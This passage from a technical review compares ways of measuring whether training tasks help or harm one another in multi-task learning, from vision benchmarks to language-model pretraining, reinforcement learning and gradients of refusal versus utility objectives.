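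The effects also changed with the size of the network and the amount of data. Standley and colleagues repeated the first five tasks with a network of 16.5 million parameters instead of 4 million, then with the larger network on only 5% of the images.

| Network and training images | Average gain | Cells showing harm, out of 20 | Edge detection trained with segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, 3.9 million | −1.2% | 9 | −34.6% |
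| Large, 3.9 million | +13.5% | 8 | +27.8% |
| Large, 200,000 | +2.6% | 12 | −21.9% |

The cells for the small and large networks had a correlation of only 0.08, so a matrix from one would have been almost useless for the other. The two matrices for the large network had a higher correlation of 0.56. The last row goes against a common expectation that joint training helps most when data is scarce.

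Some of this instability may come from the baselines. All the cells in a column share one solo network, so a poor solo run raises every value in the column. In the large network with all the data, every partner improved edge detection, by 26% to 72%, and one badly trained solo network for edges would produce that pattern. The paper omits error bars on the grounds that its test set is large, but a large test set doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs.

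Zamir and colleagues report the opposite for sequential transfer. Their recommended transfers barely changed when they varied the readout's training data 16-fold and network size 4-fold. Sequential transfer may be more stable because it depends on what an encoder has learned, not on competition for its parameters. But they judged stability by the final choice of transfers, which can stay the same even when many individual scores change, so the two findings aren't directly comparable.

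### From pairs to larger groups

Most engineers want to train more than two tasks together, but a matrix of pairs only measures tasks trained two at a time. Standley and colleagues estimate a task's loss in a larger group by averaging its losses when paired with each of the other tasks in that group. If A has a loss of 0.1 when trained with B and 0.5 with C, its estimated loss when all three are trained together is 0.3.

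With five tasks, the groupings selected this way always performed about as well as the best ones, and often equally well. However, more than half of the candidate networks were solo networks or pairs that had already been trained in full, so fewer than half had to be predicted from the averages.

*Task Grouping for Automated Multi-Task Machine Learning via Task Affinity Prediction* (Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka, 2023) reports a harder test, by the team whose 2026 method converts scores into predicted gains. They trained every pair of tasks in four datasets with 29 to 139 tasks each, then trained randomly chosen larger groups. On data about which peptides bind to which molecules, the average of the pair gains explained 40% of the variation in group gains. On the other three datasets, even a predictor trained to convert pair averages into group gains explained only 22%, 9% and 2%. Noise in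 the group results limits how high these figures could go, but on two of the datasets, predicting group gains from pair averages would have been little better than guessing.

Averages fail because the effect of a partner can depend on which other partners are present. Suppose we add a third task, C, to the two-parameter example, with the same form of loss as the others and its minimum also at x = 1. Joint training on all three tasks at equal weights then brings y to the average of the values that minimize the three individual losses.

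| C's preferred y | A's loss with B | A's loss with C | Prediction for A with both | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |

The pair results for A are identical in both cases. In the first, C is a copy of B, and together they pull y further from A's preferred value than either does alone. In the second, B and C pull in opposite directions and cancel, so A does as well as it would if trained alone, even though pairing it with either one doubles its loss.

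Three tasks can also harm one another when no two of them do. In the linear network of Wu, Zhang and Ré, described earlier, a shared layer with two units can hold the solutions to any two tasks, but not to three unrelated ones. Every cell of the matrix could therefore be zero even though the three tasks interfere when trained together.

### What a matrix costs

A full matrix for n tasks needs n solo runs and n(n − 1)/2 joint runs.

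| Tasks | Solo runs | Joint runs | Total | Total with three seeds | Possible groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 45 | 31 |
| 20 | 20 | 190 | 210 | 630 | 1,048,575 |
| 100 | 100 | 4,950 | 5,050 | 15,150 | about 10³⁰ |

A set of n tasks has 2ⁿ − 1 possible groups. With five tasks, measuring the matrix with three seeds takes more runs than training every possible group once. With twenty tasks, training every pair even once takes a lot of compute if each run takes days.

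Sequential matrices take less compute per cell because each transfer trains only a readout, but each direction needs its own run. The roughly 3,000 transfers in *Taskonomy*, many of which combined several sources, took 47,886 GPU-hours, or about 16 GPU-hours each.

The simplest way to reduce training time is to stop the runs early. Standley and colleagues trained each candidate on a single pass through 20% of the data, which cut the total training time about twentyfold. In the small network, the early losses had a correlation of 0.49 with the final ones. The groupings chosen this way were usually competitive with simple alternatives but tended to be worse than the best available. TAG, the lookahead method from the previous section, reduces training further by collecting its scores in one joint run.

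### Surrogate models fitted to sampled groups

Li, Nguyen and Zhang (2023), in *Identification of Negative Transfers in Multitask Learning Using Surrogate Models*, train on groups from the start instead of extrapolating from pairs. Their method starts with one target task and k possible partners. It trains networks on the target plus random sets of partners, all of the same size, and records the target's validation loss each time. A linear regression then gives each partner i a relevance score θᵢ, such that:

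predicted loss with partner set S = sum of θᵢ over the partners in S

A lower score means a more useful partner. The method predicts whether a new set will cause negative transfer by comparing the set's predicted loss with the measured solo loss.

In one test, each task was to predict whether people in one of 51 US census areas earned more than $50,000. With sets of five partners and 400 training runs per target, the predictions of positive or negative transfer had an average F1-score of 0.82 over four targets. F1 combines the share of predicted cases that are correct with the share of real cases found, and a perfect score is 1. Ten targets from text datasets had an average F1-score of about 0.8. The correlation between the predicted and true rankings of partner sets was also about 0.8. Li and colleagues report much lower accuracy from averaging pairwise results.

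This accuracy takes more training runs than a column of a pair matrix. With 50 possible partners, the column needs 51 runs, including the solo one, while the surrogate used 400. The paper finds that eight runs per partner are enough, so the total grows in proportion to the number of partners instead of doubling with each new one. The method makes sense for someone who cares about one target and expects to train it with several partners.

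The surrogate still gives each partner a single score, averaged over the sets in which it appeared, so it can't represent the cancellation in the second row of the three-task example, where C harms A on its own but helps A when B is present. Scoring pairs of partners would fix this, but the number of runs would then grow with k². The formula also has no constant term, so doubling the number of partners with average scores doubles the predicted loss. Scores fitted on sets of five therefore shouldn't be used for sets of ten.

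### Predicting gains from task features

Ayman and colleagues tried to use properties of the tasks to predict the gain from training a pair together. They computed 64 to 70 features per dataset, such as the distance between two tasks' training examples, the variance of the labels and the slope of each task's solo learning curve. All three of these types helped predict the gain in at least some datasets. TAG's affinity correlated strongly with the gain in two of the four datasets but was not a generally useful predictor.

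For larger groups, they trained a small neural network to predict the gain and used it to guide a search. The search moves a random task to a different group and checks the predicted loss. If the network predicts an improvement, the search trains the new groups to measure their real loss. Otherwise it usually rejects the move, but occasionally trains the groups anyway, at first one time in ten. They retrain the network on the new results as the search goes on. Prediction errors can therefore waste training runs or miss good moves, but the final choice of groups uses only measured results.

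On exam scores from 139 schools, with each school as a task, the search's groups had a total error of 78.7, compared with 86.5 when each school had its own network and 116.3 when one network was trained on all schools. A random search with at least as many training runs reached 91.1. The paper claims the search also beat the best groupings from standard clustering methods, but its figures show slightly lower losses for those groupings on all four datasets. The features don't remove the need for pair runs, since the average pair gain was one of the best predictors for groups.

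### Grad-TAG

Li, Sharma and Zhang (2024), in *Scalable Multitask Learning Using Gradient-based Estimation of Task Affinity*, avoid most of the training runs. Their method, Grad-TAG, relies on the fact that a network's output is nearly a linear function of its parameters as long as they don't move far. It has four main steps:

1. Train one network on all the tasks together.
2. For every training example, compute the gradient of the network's output with respect to the parameters. Compress it to a few hundred numbers with a random projection, which roughly preserves the distances between gradients.
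3. For each pair or group of interest, fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the compressed gradients. Its coefficients estimate how the parameters would change if the network trained further on that group alone.
4. Apply the estimated change to the network and measure the performance of each task.

The regression in step 3 takes very little compute compared with training, so the method can evaluate thousands of groups. Averaging over several starting networks makes the estimates more stable. The linear approximation was fairly accurate in tests on a graph network and two language models. When fine-tuning moved the parameters by up to 10% of their norm, the squared error in the output was at most 3.5% of the squared output. On two datasets, 94% of networks fine-tuned on random groups stayed within that range.

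Li and colleagues report estimates within 2.7% of the true affinities, using about 3% of the computation of full training. These results are for groups of ten among 100 tasks on a YouTube social network, where each cell of the matrix averages the results of all sampled groups that contain both tasks. For pairs, the error was 5.7%, with 45 times less computation than full training. GPU time fell by smaller factors, 5 for groups and 11 for pairs.

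These percentages make the estimates sound more precise than they are. The paper measures error as:

distance = sum of squared errors / sum of squared true values

The typical relative error is the square root of this distance, or about 16% for groups and 24% for pairs. The true values are the tasks' raw test results, not their gains over solo training. If each task's results vary by about 5% depending on its partners, filling in every cell with that task's average would give a distance of only 0.25% without identifying a single good or bad partner. A distance of 2.7% therefore doesn't show that the method can detect negative transfer.

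Grad-TAG's groupings are better evidence. Networks trained on them beat networks trained on single tasks by 2.1% on the YouTube data and by 1.9% on a language test, and they matched or beat other grouping methods that needed far more computation. The estimates must therefore contain useful information about which tasks to train together, even if individual cells are unreliable. The estimates also describe further training of a network that has already learned all the tasks, and training a network from scratch on two of them might give quite different results.

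The language test is a small example of a matrix for instruction tuning, the stage that trains a language model to follow written instructions. It used T5-Base, a small language model, and counted 100 instructions as separate tasks, although they all asked whether one sentence follows from another. Interference between wordings of one question may be a poor guide to interference between more distinct tasks, such as summarising and translating.

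### Languages in pretraining

The largest recent matrix for language models covers 38 languages. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, studied models with 2 billion parameters that learn two languages in equal parts. Their score compares how much text a model needs to reach a fixed loss in the target language:

transfer score = 2 − (tokens the bilingual model needs / tokens the monolingual model needed)

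The monolingual model trains on 42 billion tokens, each a word or part of a word. If the bilingual model needs 84 billion, half of them in the target language, the score is 0 and the partner language made no difference. The score is +0.5 if it needs 63 billion and −0.5 if it needs 105 billion. The score measures training speed, unlike the joint-training gain, which compares final losses. In the two-parameter example, the score would have no finite value once the solo loss fell below 1.0, because joint training never reaches a loss that low.

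Language pairs that share a script had an average score of −0.23, compared with −0.39 for those that don't. Related languages such as Swedish and Norwegian helped each other, while Urdu and Pashto showed marked interference with every other language. English was among the five best partners for 19 of the 30 languages in the main chart. Unlike the vision task pairs, most language pairs had similar scores in both directions.

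Longpre and colleagues measured only 80 pairs directly. They estimated the rest of the matrix's 1,444 cells from other training results, with an R² of 0.85, so the estimation method could account for some of the matrix's symmetry.

### Domains in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning now trains language models on several kinds of reasoning, such as mathematics, coding and logic puzzles. Many of the matrices for this stage show how a model trained on one domain performs on another that it wasn't trained on, so they are neither joint nor sequential in the sense used above. They measure how far a skill generalises, not whether two objectives compete.

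The results depend heavily on the starting model. In *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025), puzzle training often improved mathematics but had inconsistent effects on coding. Training on code helped an instruction-tuned model reason in other domains but could hold back the base model. *When Domains Interact* (2026) found that training on other domains did little for puzzles, whereas training on puzzles brought accuracy to around 30%. The paper suggests that the model saw few puzzles in pretraining.

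*When Domains Interact* also finds that order matters when training on two domains. Training on mathematics and then science improved science accuracy by 2.5 points over training on science alone. Among six two-domain results for mathematics, the highest accuracy (83.3%) and the lowest (77.8%) both came from combining it with science. A matrix with one cell for each pair of domains would not show that difference.

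An average score can also hide interference within a single domain. *To Mix or To Merge* (2026) compared a model trained only on mathematics with one trained on several domains, using 30 competition problems and 64 attempts at each. The mixed model did better on 16 problems, worse on 11 and equally well on 3. The paper interprets this as evidence that gains and interference coexist. But if either model were equally likely to do better on each of the 27 untied problems, a split at least this uneven would occur more than 40% of the time. Two models trained only on mathematics with different random seeds might also differ on many problems, and without that comparison the 11 losses can't be attributed to the other domains.

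A cleaner test would run solo, sequential and joint training from the same base model. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* (2026) includes all three for mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing in a 4-billion-parameter model. Its sequential runs use one fixed order and its joint runs mix all four domains, so the results allow a comparison of training methods but don't provide a matrix of task pairs.

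### Does interference shrink as models grow?

In multilingual pretraining, interference seems to shrink as models get larger. Longpre and colleagues compared multilingual models with monolingual ones of the same size, trained on the same number of tokens. Adding languages raised the loss on each one, but by less in larger models. If the token count covers all languages together, as the notation suggests, each new language also leaves less text for the others, so part of the increase in loss comes from having less data rather than from interference. The comparison varied only the number of languages, so it doesn't show whether the scores for particular pairs improve with size.

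*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) repeated an earlier analysis on a model with 32 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning on mixed domains matched or beat single-domain training on most benchmarks, and the paper reports "no strong signs of domain interference". Mixed training could still have reduced performance on a few benchmarks.

The vision results suggest some caution about averages, since the larger network raised the average gain from −1.2% to +13.5% but reduced the number of harmed cells only from nine to eight. More parameters can help when tasks compete for capacity, but not when two objectives require different outputs for the same input. If A and B in the two-parameter example both depended on a single output y, with a target of 1 for A and −1 for B, a network of any size would be unable to meet both targets.

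### Ground truth for one set-up

A joint-training matrix is the closest measure to ground truth for interference between pairs, because a held-out test after full training reflects the combined effects of curvature, noise, the optimiser and generalisation. But each result applies only to the model, data, loss weights and training length that produced it. Reweighting the losses alone can remove most of the harm to one task, as the first section showed.

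Training length matters just as much. The table below gives B's gain from training with A, as a fraction of B's loss when trained alone, when both runs use a learning rate of 0.1 and stop after the same number of steps.

| Steps | B's solo loss | B's joint loss | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.31 | 1.32 | −1% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 1.05 | −24% |
| 10 | 0.62 | 1.01 | −62% |
| Until training settles | 0.50 | 1.00 | −100% |

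A researcher who stopped after one step would call the tasks compatible. The same could happen with a large language model, because a full matrix is usually practical only with shorter runs or a smaller model. The correlation between the small and large vision networks was 0.08, so such a matrix may not describe the model the engineer plans to train.

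## Which measure predicts best when all are tried on the same tasks?

The correlations in earlier sections come from different tasks, networks and definitions of gain, so finding the best measure requires a study that tries several on the same tasks. Azorin and colleagues compared six scores on five vision tasks. Ayman and colleagues compared fewer gradient scores on four datasets and added their own method, ETAP, which corrects a gradient score using some measured gains.

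### Six scores on five vision tasks

Azorin and colleagues used 726,149 indoor images from *Taskonomy* and the same five tasks as Standley and colleagues: segmentation, keypoint detection, edge detection, depth estimation and surface orientation. They trained one solo network for each task and one joint network for each of the ten pairs. Each joint network gives two gains, one per task, so there are 20 gains to predict.

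Their new score, label injection, involves no joint training. It trains the target's solo network again with the partner's correct label as an extra input, and measures how much the test loss improves:

label injection = (solo loss − loss with the partner's label) / loss with the partner's label

They applied the three tests described in the first section: correlation with the gain, ranking of partners, and choice of the best partner.

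| Score | What it compares | Correlation over all 20 gains | Average rank correlation | Best partner found, out of 5 targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree distance | Positions in a similarity tree of tasks | 0.08 | 0.20 | 2 |
| Attribution similarity | Parts of the image that two solo networks rely on | 0.08 | 0.27 | 1 |
| Representation similarity | Images that two solo networks treat as alike | −0.15 | 0.20 | 1 |
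| Label injection | Solo loss with and without the partner's label | 0.47 | 0.47 | 4 |
| Gradient cosine | Task gradients in the joint network | −0.08 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Lookahead affinity | Loss before and after a trial step | −0.02 | 0.27 | 0 |

Label injection did best on all three tests, but its lead in ranking partners is tiny. With four possible partners per target, there are 30 pairs of partners to put in order. Label injection got 22 right, gradient cosine 21 and lookahead affinity 19, while guessing would get about 15. The difference between cosine and lookahead in finding the best partner is even less meaningful, because cosine's one success was for depth, where the best partner beat lookahead's choice by 0.1 percentage points.

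Some of the wrong choices led to much worse results. Keypoints ranked as the best partner for edge detection under every score except label injection, but pairing the two made edge detection 8.7% worse. Pairing it with surface orientation instead would have made it 78% better.

The signs of the raw scores were also poor predictors of whether joint training would help or harm the target. All ten cosines were positive, between 0.004 and 0.084, yet joint training harmed the target in 12 of the 20 cases. Predicting benefit from a positive score and harm from a negative one would have been right 8 times with the cosine, 11 times with lookahead affinity and 14 times with label injection. Always predicting harm would have been right 12 times.

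### One pair, two very different gains

A symmetric score misses differences in how much two tasks help each other. Edge detection gained 78.05% from surface orientation, but surface orientation gained only 2.18% from edge detection. The cosine for the pair was 0.006 in both directions. Lookahead affinity can differ by direction, but here it ranked the two directions incorrectly, with a higher score for the effect of edge detection on surface orientation (0.27) than for the reverse (0.16). Label injection ranked them correctly, at 23.8% for edge detection and 2.4% for surface orientation.

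A symmetric score gives each pair of tasks a single value, so at best it can match the average of the pair's two gains. Those averages correlate at only 0.69 with the 20 individual gains.

### What label injection measures

Label injection measures whether the partner task's answer helps predict the target task's answer. It doesn't test whether the two tasks can share parameters. Suppose A and B share a single output, and A's label is always the opposite of B's. Label injection would rate B an excellent partner because B's label determines A's, but no shared output could satisfy both tasks.

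Similarly, in the benchmark, adding the surface-orientation label improved depth estimation by 66%, while joint training with surface orientation made it 0.45% worse.

Much of label injection's success also comes from one helpful partner task, surface orientation. It was the best partner for all four other tasks, so always choosing it would have matched label injection's four successes. Without the four gains that came from surface orientation, label injection's correlation falls from 0.47 to 0.33.

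Label injection doesn't save any training either. For n tasks, it needs n² half-size networks, of which n are solo networks and n(n − 1) have an injected label. Measuring every pair directly takes the same amount of computation, with n half-size solo networks and n(n − 1)/2 full-size joint ones. Label injection is interesting as evidence about why tasks help each other, but an engineer who only needs to know the gains might as well measure them directly.

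### How little 20 gains can settle

A correlation over four partners must exceed 0.95 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so a value such as 0.79 for cosine on segmentation means little by itself. The benchmark reports 30 such correlations, one for each pairing of score and target. Five of them exceed 0.95, compared with the one or two that would do so by chance, and no score exceeds it for more than two targets.

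Over all 20 gains, the 95% interval is about 0.03 to 0.76 for label injection and −0.50 to 0.38 for gradient cosine. These intervals are too narrow because they were computed as if the gains were independent, but the gains share five solo networks and ten joint ones. Gradient cosine could therefore be moderately useful, and label injection could be nearly useless.

The set-up is another reason to doubt the results. Azorin and colleagues trained only one network for each single task or pair, so they could not measure how much results varied between runs, and their test images came from only four buildings. The half-size solo networks also make the gains harder to interpret, as the first section explained. Lookahead affinity was measured only once per epoch, or 50 times in a run. The benchmark may therefore underrate this method, since Fifty and colleagues, who proposed it, had found that it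 did worse when they measured less often.

### ETAP's gradient score

Ayman and colleagues presented ETAP at ICLR in 2026. It trains on all the tasks in one joint run. At each step, it uses the gradients to compute the first-order part of lookahead affinity, η(g_i · g_j)/L_j, without a trial step or the curvature term. If the optimiser uses momentum, which carries over part of earlier steps, the score includes that part too. ETAP averages the score over the run.

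In the two-parameter example with a learning rate of 0.1, the score of A on B is 0 at (0, 0), −6.7% at (0.5, 0) and −10% at (1, 0). The corresponding lookahead affinities are −0.7%, −7.2% and −10.5%.

ETAP's scoring run took 71% less time than TAG's on one dataset but only 9% less on another. The paper gives two different time savings for CelebA, 46% in one place and 64% (from 6.88 to 2.51 hours) in another.

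### From scores to predicted gains

For a group of three or more tasks, ETAP averages the other members' scores on the target. It then uses a small set of groups with measured gains to turn these averages into predictions, in two stages:

1. Fit a spline, a smooth curve built from short polynomial pieces, that converts a group's score into a gain. The curve can correct the scale and allow for a relationship that isn't a straight line.
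2. Fit a regression to the errors that remain. Its only inputs are which tasks are in the group, so it learns how much each task's presence raises or lowers the gain beyond what the spline predicts.

Ayman and colleagues say the second stage captures higher-order interactions, but their regression adds a fixed amount for each task present, so it can't represent the cancellation in the three-task example from the previous section.

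ETAP was tested on nine facial attributes from CelebA, seven series of measurements from an electricity transformer, ten peptide-binding tasks and passenger numbers on ten bus routes. The table gives each method's correlation with measured gains. MTGNet is a neural network that learns to predict gains from measured groups alone, and Grad-TAG is the regression-based method from the previous section.

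| What each method predicts | CelebA | Transformer | Peptides | Buses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs: TAG's lookahead affinity | 0.16 | 0.43 | 0.33 | 0.10 |
| Pairs: Grad-TAG | 0.09 | −0.27 | 0.28 | −0.22 |
| Pairs: ETAP's gradient score | 0.32 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Groups: TAG | 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Groups: MTGNet, 10 measured groups | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.34 | 0.61 |
| Groups: ETAP, 10 measured groups | 0.45 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.74 |

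ETAP's gradient score beat TAG's on all four datasets, although it only approximates what TAG measures. One possible reason is that TAG's measure includes a curvature term, which penalises partners with noisy gradients. If so, a more accurate measure of a single step can predict the outcome of a whole run less well.

The margins are still uncertain. The paper reports a spread of ±0.00 for both scores on CelebA, but that reflects only repeated measurements on the same nine tasks. Even if the 72 ordered pairs are independent, the 95% interval around 0.32 runs from about 0.10 to 0.51.

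### How much comes from the gradients?

Two of the paper's side experiments help separate the gradients' contribution from that of the measured gains. One replaced the spline with a straight line, which only rescales the scores, so the resulting correlation reflects the gradients alone. The other ran ETAP with and without the regression on the remaining errors, using ten measured groups.

| Version of ETAP | CelebA | Transformer | Peptides | Buses |
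|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient scores and a straight line | 0.37 | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Gradient scores and a spline | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| Spline only, 10 measured groups | 0.31 | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.66 |
| Spline and regression, 10 measured groups | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Gradients alone could explain at most 12% to 38% of the variation in group gains, compared with 20% to 72% for the complete method. On the transformer data, nearly all of the improvement comes from the spline. On CelebA and the peptide data, it comes from the regression, which does not use gradients.

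The rise in correlation from 0.45 to 0.84 on the transformer data may overstate the improvement in choosing partners for a given target. A task's scores depend on the size of its loss, so different targets may have scores in different ranges. If the correlation pools all seven targets, as it appears to, a flexible curve could raise it by learning which range belongs to which target and predicting that target's average gain regardless of partner.

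Gradients seem to improve predictions even when measured gains are available, though on three of the four datasets they raise the correlation by only 0.05 to 0.10. The linear surrogate of Li, Nguyen and Zhang, described in the previous section, predicts a target's result from the list of partners and uses no gradients. With 21 to 37 measured groups, ETAP, which also uses gradients, had higher correlations than the surrogate on all four datasets: 0.57 against 0.49 on CelebA, 0.64 against 0.35 on the transformer data, 0.62 against 0.57 on peptides and 0.77 against 0.67 on buses.

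In that comparison, ETAP's correlation on the transformer data was 0.64 with 21 measured groups, oddly lower than the 0.84 in the main results, which used only ten. On the same data, its predictions of whether a group would help or harm had an F1-score of just 0.31, so a fairly high correlation again went with poor predictions of the sign.

ETAP's advantage over an earlier predictor from the same team depends on the dataset. The earlier predictor uses task features and the results of training every pair of tasks, so it needs 45 pair runs for ten tasks. With ten measured groups and total group gain as the target, the earlier predictor reached 0.76 on peptides and ETAP reached 0.75. On buses, the earlier predictor reached 0.05 and ETAP reached 0.42.

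Ayman and colleagues did not test Standley and colleagues' method, which is plain averaging of measured pair gains. It would have taken 21 to 45 joint runs for seven to ten tasks, and they measured up to 75 groups in some of their experiments. It's a pity they left it out, since averaging is the obvious alternative for an engineer who can do a few dozen runs.

Better predictions usually led to better groups, but not always. With four groups, ETAP's groupings achieved about 82% of the possible improvement over joint training on the transformer data, 63% on buses, 37% on CelebA and none on peptides. TAG's groups had a higher loss than ETAP's in ten of twelve comparisons, but the difference was often smaller than the spread between runs.

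### Newer tests on language models

Recent work on language models gives little reason to expect much more from low-compute measures. *From Transfer Probes to Expert Grouping* (Wu, 2026) tested whether short training runs, called probes, could be used to decide which kinds of data should share an adapter. Five branches of mathematics and two kinds of programming had to share four adapters. Each probe trained a new adapter on one kind of data, and Wu measured the change in accuracy on all seven.

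A model fitted to these probes predicted that its chosen grouping would beat one based on subject labels by 2.0 percentage points. The chosen grouping instead did 2.4 points worse (95% interval 1.1 to 3.8), and its result was indistinguishable from that of spreading all the data evenly over the adapters. Wu lists several possible reasons, including that the real training started from a different state than the probes and used mixed data. The method also picked the grouping with the highest of many noisy predicted scores, which favours predictions that are too high. Wu trained each grouping only once, and the technical report has not been peer reviewed.

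Gradient cosine has done no better in reinforcement learning on several domains. In *One Step, One Lead* (2026), the cosine was positive in nine of 16 repeated measurements, but the next update could still substantially harm a task when the gradients agreed. *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair* found a cosine near zero between mathematics and question answering throughout training, although mathematics performance later fell.

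*Demystifying Mergeability* (2026) reports a result more favourable to gradient measures. It compared many pairwise measures across five model-merging methods and two base models, and distance between gradients was among the most consistent predictors of a poor merge. That distance depends on the lengths of the gradients as well as the angle between them. The result may not apply to joint training, which merging doesn't involve.

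### The measures side by side

The table gives the highest and lowest correlations over whole sets of pairs or groups. It omits correlations for single targets, which are unreliable. The third column gives the number of training runs for ten tasks, including any solo runs the method needs. The correlations for averaging pair gains are the square roots of the shares of variation explained in the team's 2023 study, 40% and 2%.

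| Measure | What it needs | Runs for 10 tasks | Differs by direction? | Highest correlation | Lowest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient cosine | Task gradients | 1 | No | 0.71, toxicity pairs (Zhang and Cheng) | −0.08, vision pairs (Azorin and colleagues) |
| Lookahead affinity | Trial steps | 1, slowed by the trial steps | Yes | 0.47, transformer groups (Ayman and colleagues) | −0.02, vision pairs (Azorin and colleagues) |
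| ETAP's gradient score alone | Task gradients and losses | 1 | Yes | 0.62, bus groups | 0.32, CelebA pairs |
| Grad-TAG, for pairs | Gradients for each example | 1, plus regressions | Yes | 0.28, peptides | −0.27, transformer |
| Label injection | The partner's labels as input | 100 | Yes | 0.47, vision pairs | No second study |
| Linear surrogate | Measured groups | 47 | Yes | 0.67, buses | 0.35, transformer |
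| Complete ETAP | Gradients and 10 measured groups | 21 | Yes | 0.84, transformer | 0.45, CelebA |
| Average of pair gains, for groups | Every pair trained | 55 | Yes | About 0.63, peptides | About 0.14 |

Cosine and lookahead take a single run only if one network trains on all ten tasks. Azorin and colleagues used a separate network for each pair, which would take 45 runs for ten tasks. Mueller and colleagues also found almost no relationship between cosine and accuracy on CIFAR-100.

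If only one training run is possible, ETAP's gradient score has the best record, though mostly in tests by its inventors. With about twenty more runs for ten tasks, half to train single-task networks and half to train and measure groups of tasks, an engineer can also fit ETAP's corrections, which raised the correlation on all four datasets.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from pooling results across targets. In the vision benchmark, the correlation between gradient cosine and gain averaged 0.23 within single targets, but was −0.08 when all targets were pooled. Depth and surface orientation had the highest average cosines and the lowest average gains, which pulled the pooled figure down. For an engineer with a fixed target, the within-target correlation is the relevant one.

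*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) gives a larger example, using vectors that make a language model perform a task. The pooled correlation between the vectors' cosine similarity and their success on new prompts ranged from −0.20 to +0.13 across models. Some of these correlations were highly statistically significant, but they mostly reflected which tasks were easy. Cosine similarity explained at most 1.1 percentage points of the variation in success beyond what the task itself explained.

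Shared inputs explain less than Zhang and Cheng suggest, because the cosine failed on the vision benchmark even though every image there had labels for all five tasks. Zhang and Cheng also averaged the benefit over both tasks in a pair, which suits a symmetric score. However, averaging the vision results in the same way gives a correlation of −0.12.

When gains are divided by the joint loss, a better solo network can change their signs and the correlations pooled across targets, but not the correlation within a target, because it multiplies every value of (1 + gain) for that target by the same factor. For example, if a full-size solo network had cut the solo loss on edge detection by 30%, the gain from surface orientation would have been 25% instead of 78%. The formula for the gain matters less here. Dividing the 20 vision gains by the solo loss instead of the joint loss changes label injection's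 correlation from 0.47 to 0.52 and the cosine's from −0.08 to −0.03.

How well a measure predicts transfer also depends on the model, even when the tasks stay the same. *Can Embedding Similarity Predict Cross-Lingual Transfer?* (2026) compared 132 pairs of African languages on recognising names in text. The average cosine between two languages' representations had a rank correlation with transfer of 0.35 in one model, 0.10 in another and 0.52 in a third. The study tested sequential transfer, but there is no obvious reason to expect more stable correlations in joint training.

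Small samples would produce large disagreements even if every study used the same method. With 20 independent pairs, a score with no predictive value would show a correlation beyond ±0.44 about one time in twenty. With 66 pairs, as in the toxicity data, the equivalent limit is ±0.24, so chance alone is unlikely to explain Zhang and Cheng's correlation of 0.71. Chance could easily explain most of the differences between scores in the vision benchmark.

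## What have these measures found between alignment objectives in language models?

Most of the evidence so far comes from tasks with clear right answers, such as those involving images or molecules. In language models, researchers have mainly studied the conflict between refusing harmful requests and doing some other task well. Fine-tuning a safe model can weaken its refusals, even if the new data is harmless. Training a model to refuse more can also lower its scores on maths and general knowledge, a drop often called the alignment tax.

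Four studies compare the gradients of the two objectives. Three try to protect a model's refusals while it learns a user's task: *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), *SafeGrad* (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) and *NeuronGuard* (Gao, Quan and colleagues, 2026). *NeuronGuard* also defends against attacks that switch off individual neurons. The fourth, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (Cai, Wen and colleagues, 2026), tries to protect general ability while a model learns to refuse.

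### What goes into a safety gradient

Safety has no loss of its own, so each study needs a substitute. Studies usually take a set of harmful requests, each with a written refusal, and compute a loss that is low when the model gives the words of the refusal a high probability. The gradient of this loss is the safety gradient. The utility gradient comes from the same kind of loss on correct answers to another task.

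| Study | Safety objective | Other objective | Parameters compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Refusals; the training method uses a single example | Maths, code or harmful answers, in batches of 64 | Weight matrices |
| Yi and colleagues | 100 harmful requests with safe responses | Sentiment, news topics or maths, mixed with harmful answers, in batches of 10 | Adapters |
| Gao and colleagues | Refusals, with and without the neurons most linked to safety | Sentiment, news topics, grammar or maths | Adapters |
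| Cai and colleagues | 500 harmful requests | 500 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge test | One matrix in each attention head |

A model that refused every request would have just as low a refusal loss on harmful requests. A negative cosine therefore shows that training on a task works against these refusals, but it doesn't establish a broader conflict between harmlessness and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues' single example is a request to bypass safety checks, answered with a two-sentence refusal. They report that its main gradient directions overlap with those from a full batch of safety examples by more than 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1.

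Yi and colleagues prefer a different safety loss, the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's word probabilities on harmful requests have shifted from those of the original model. The two models are identical at the start of fine-tuning, so the loss and its gradient are both zero, and the cosine is undefined until training has changed the model.

### Preference and reward gradients

All four studies use supervised losses, with fixed target answers or probabilities. Developers also align models with preference data and reinforcement learning, which produce different gradients.

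Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*, give each objective its own direct preference optimisation loss. For each pair of answers, the loss is:

loss = −log σ(β × margin)

The margin is how much more the model favours the preferred answer than a frozen reference model does. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. Training starts from the reference model, where the margin is zero and the gradient is:

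gradient = −(β/2) × (gradient of the preferred answer's log-probability − gradient of the rejected answer's log-probability)

Suppose two objectives, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, use the same pairs of answers. Their gradients for a pair are identical if they prefer the same answer and exactly opposite, with a cosine of −1, if they prefer different ones. If gradients from different pairs are unrelated and about equally long, the cosine for a small batch is roughly 1 − 2f, where f is the share of pairs on which the objectives disagree. A disagreement rate of 30% therefore gives a cosine of about +0.4, and an engineer could get the same information by counting the pairs on which the labels differ.

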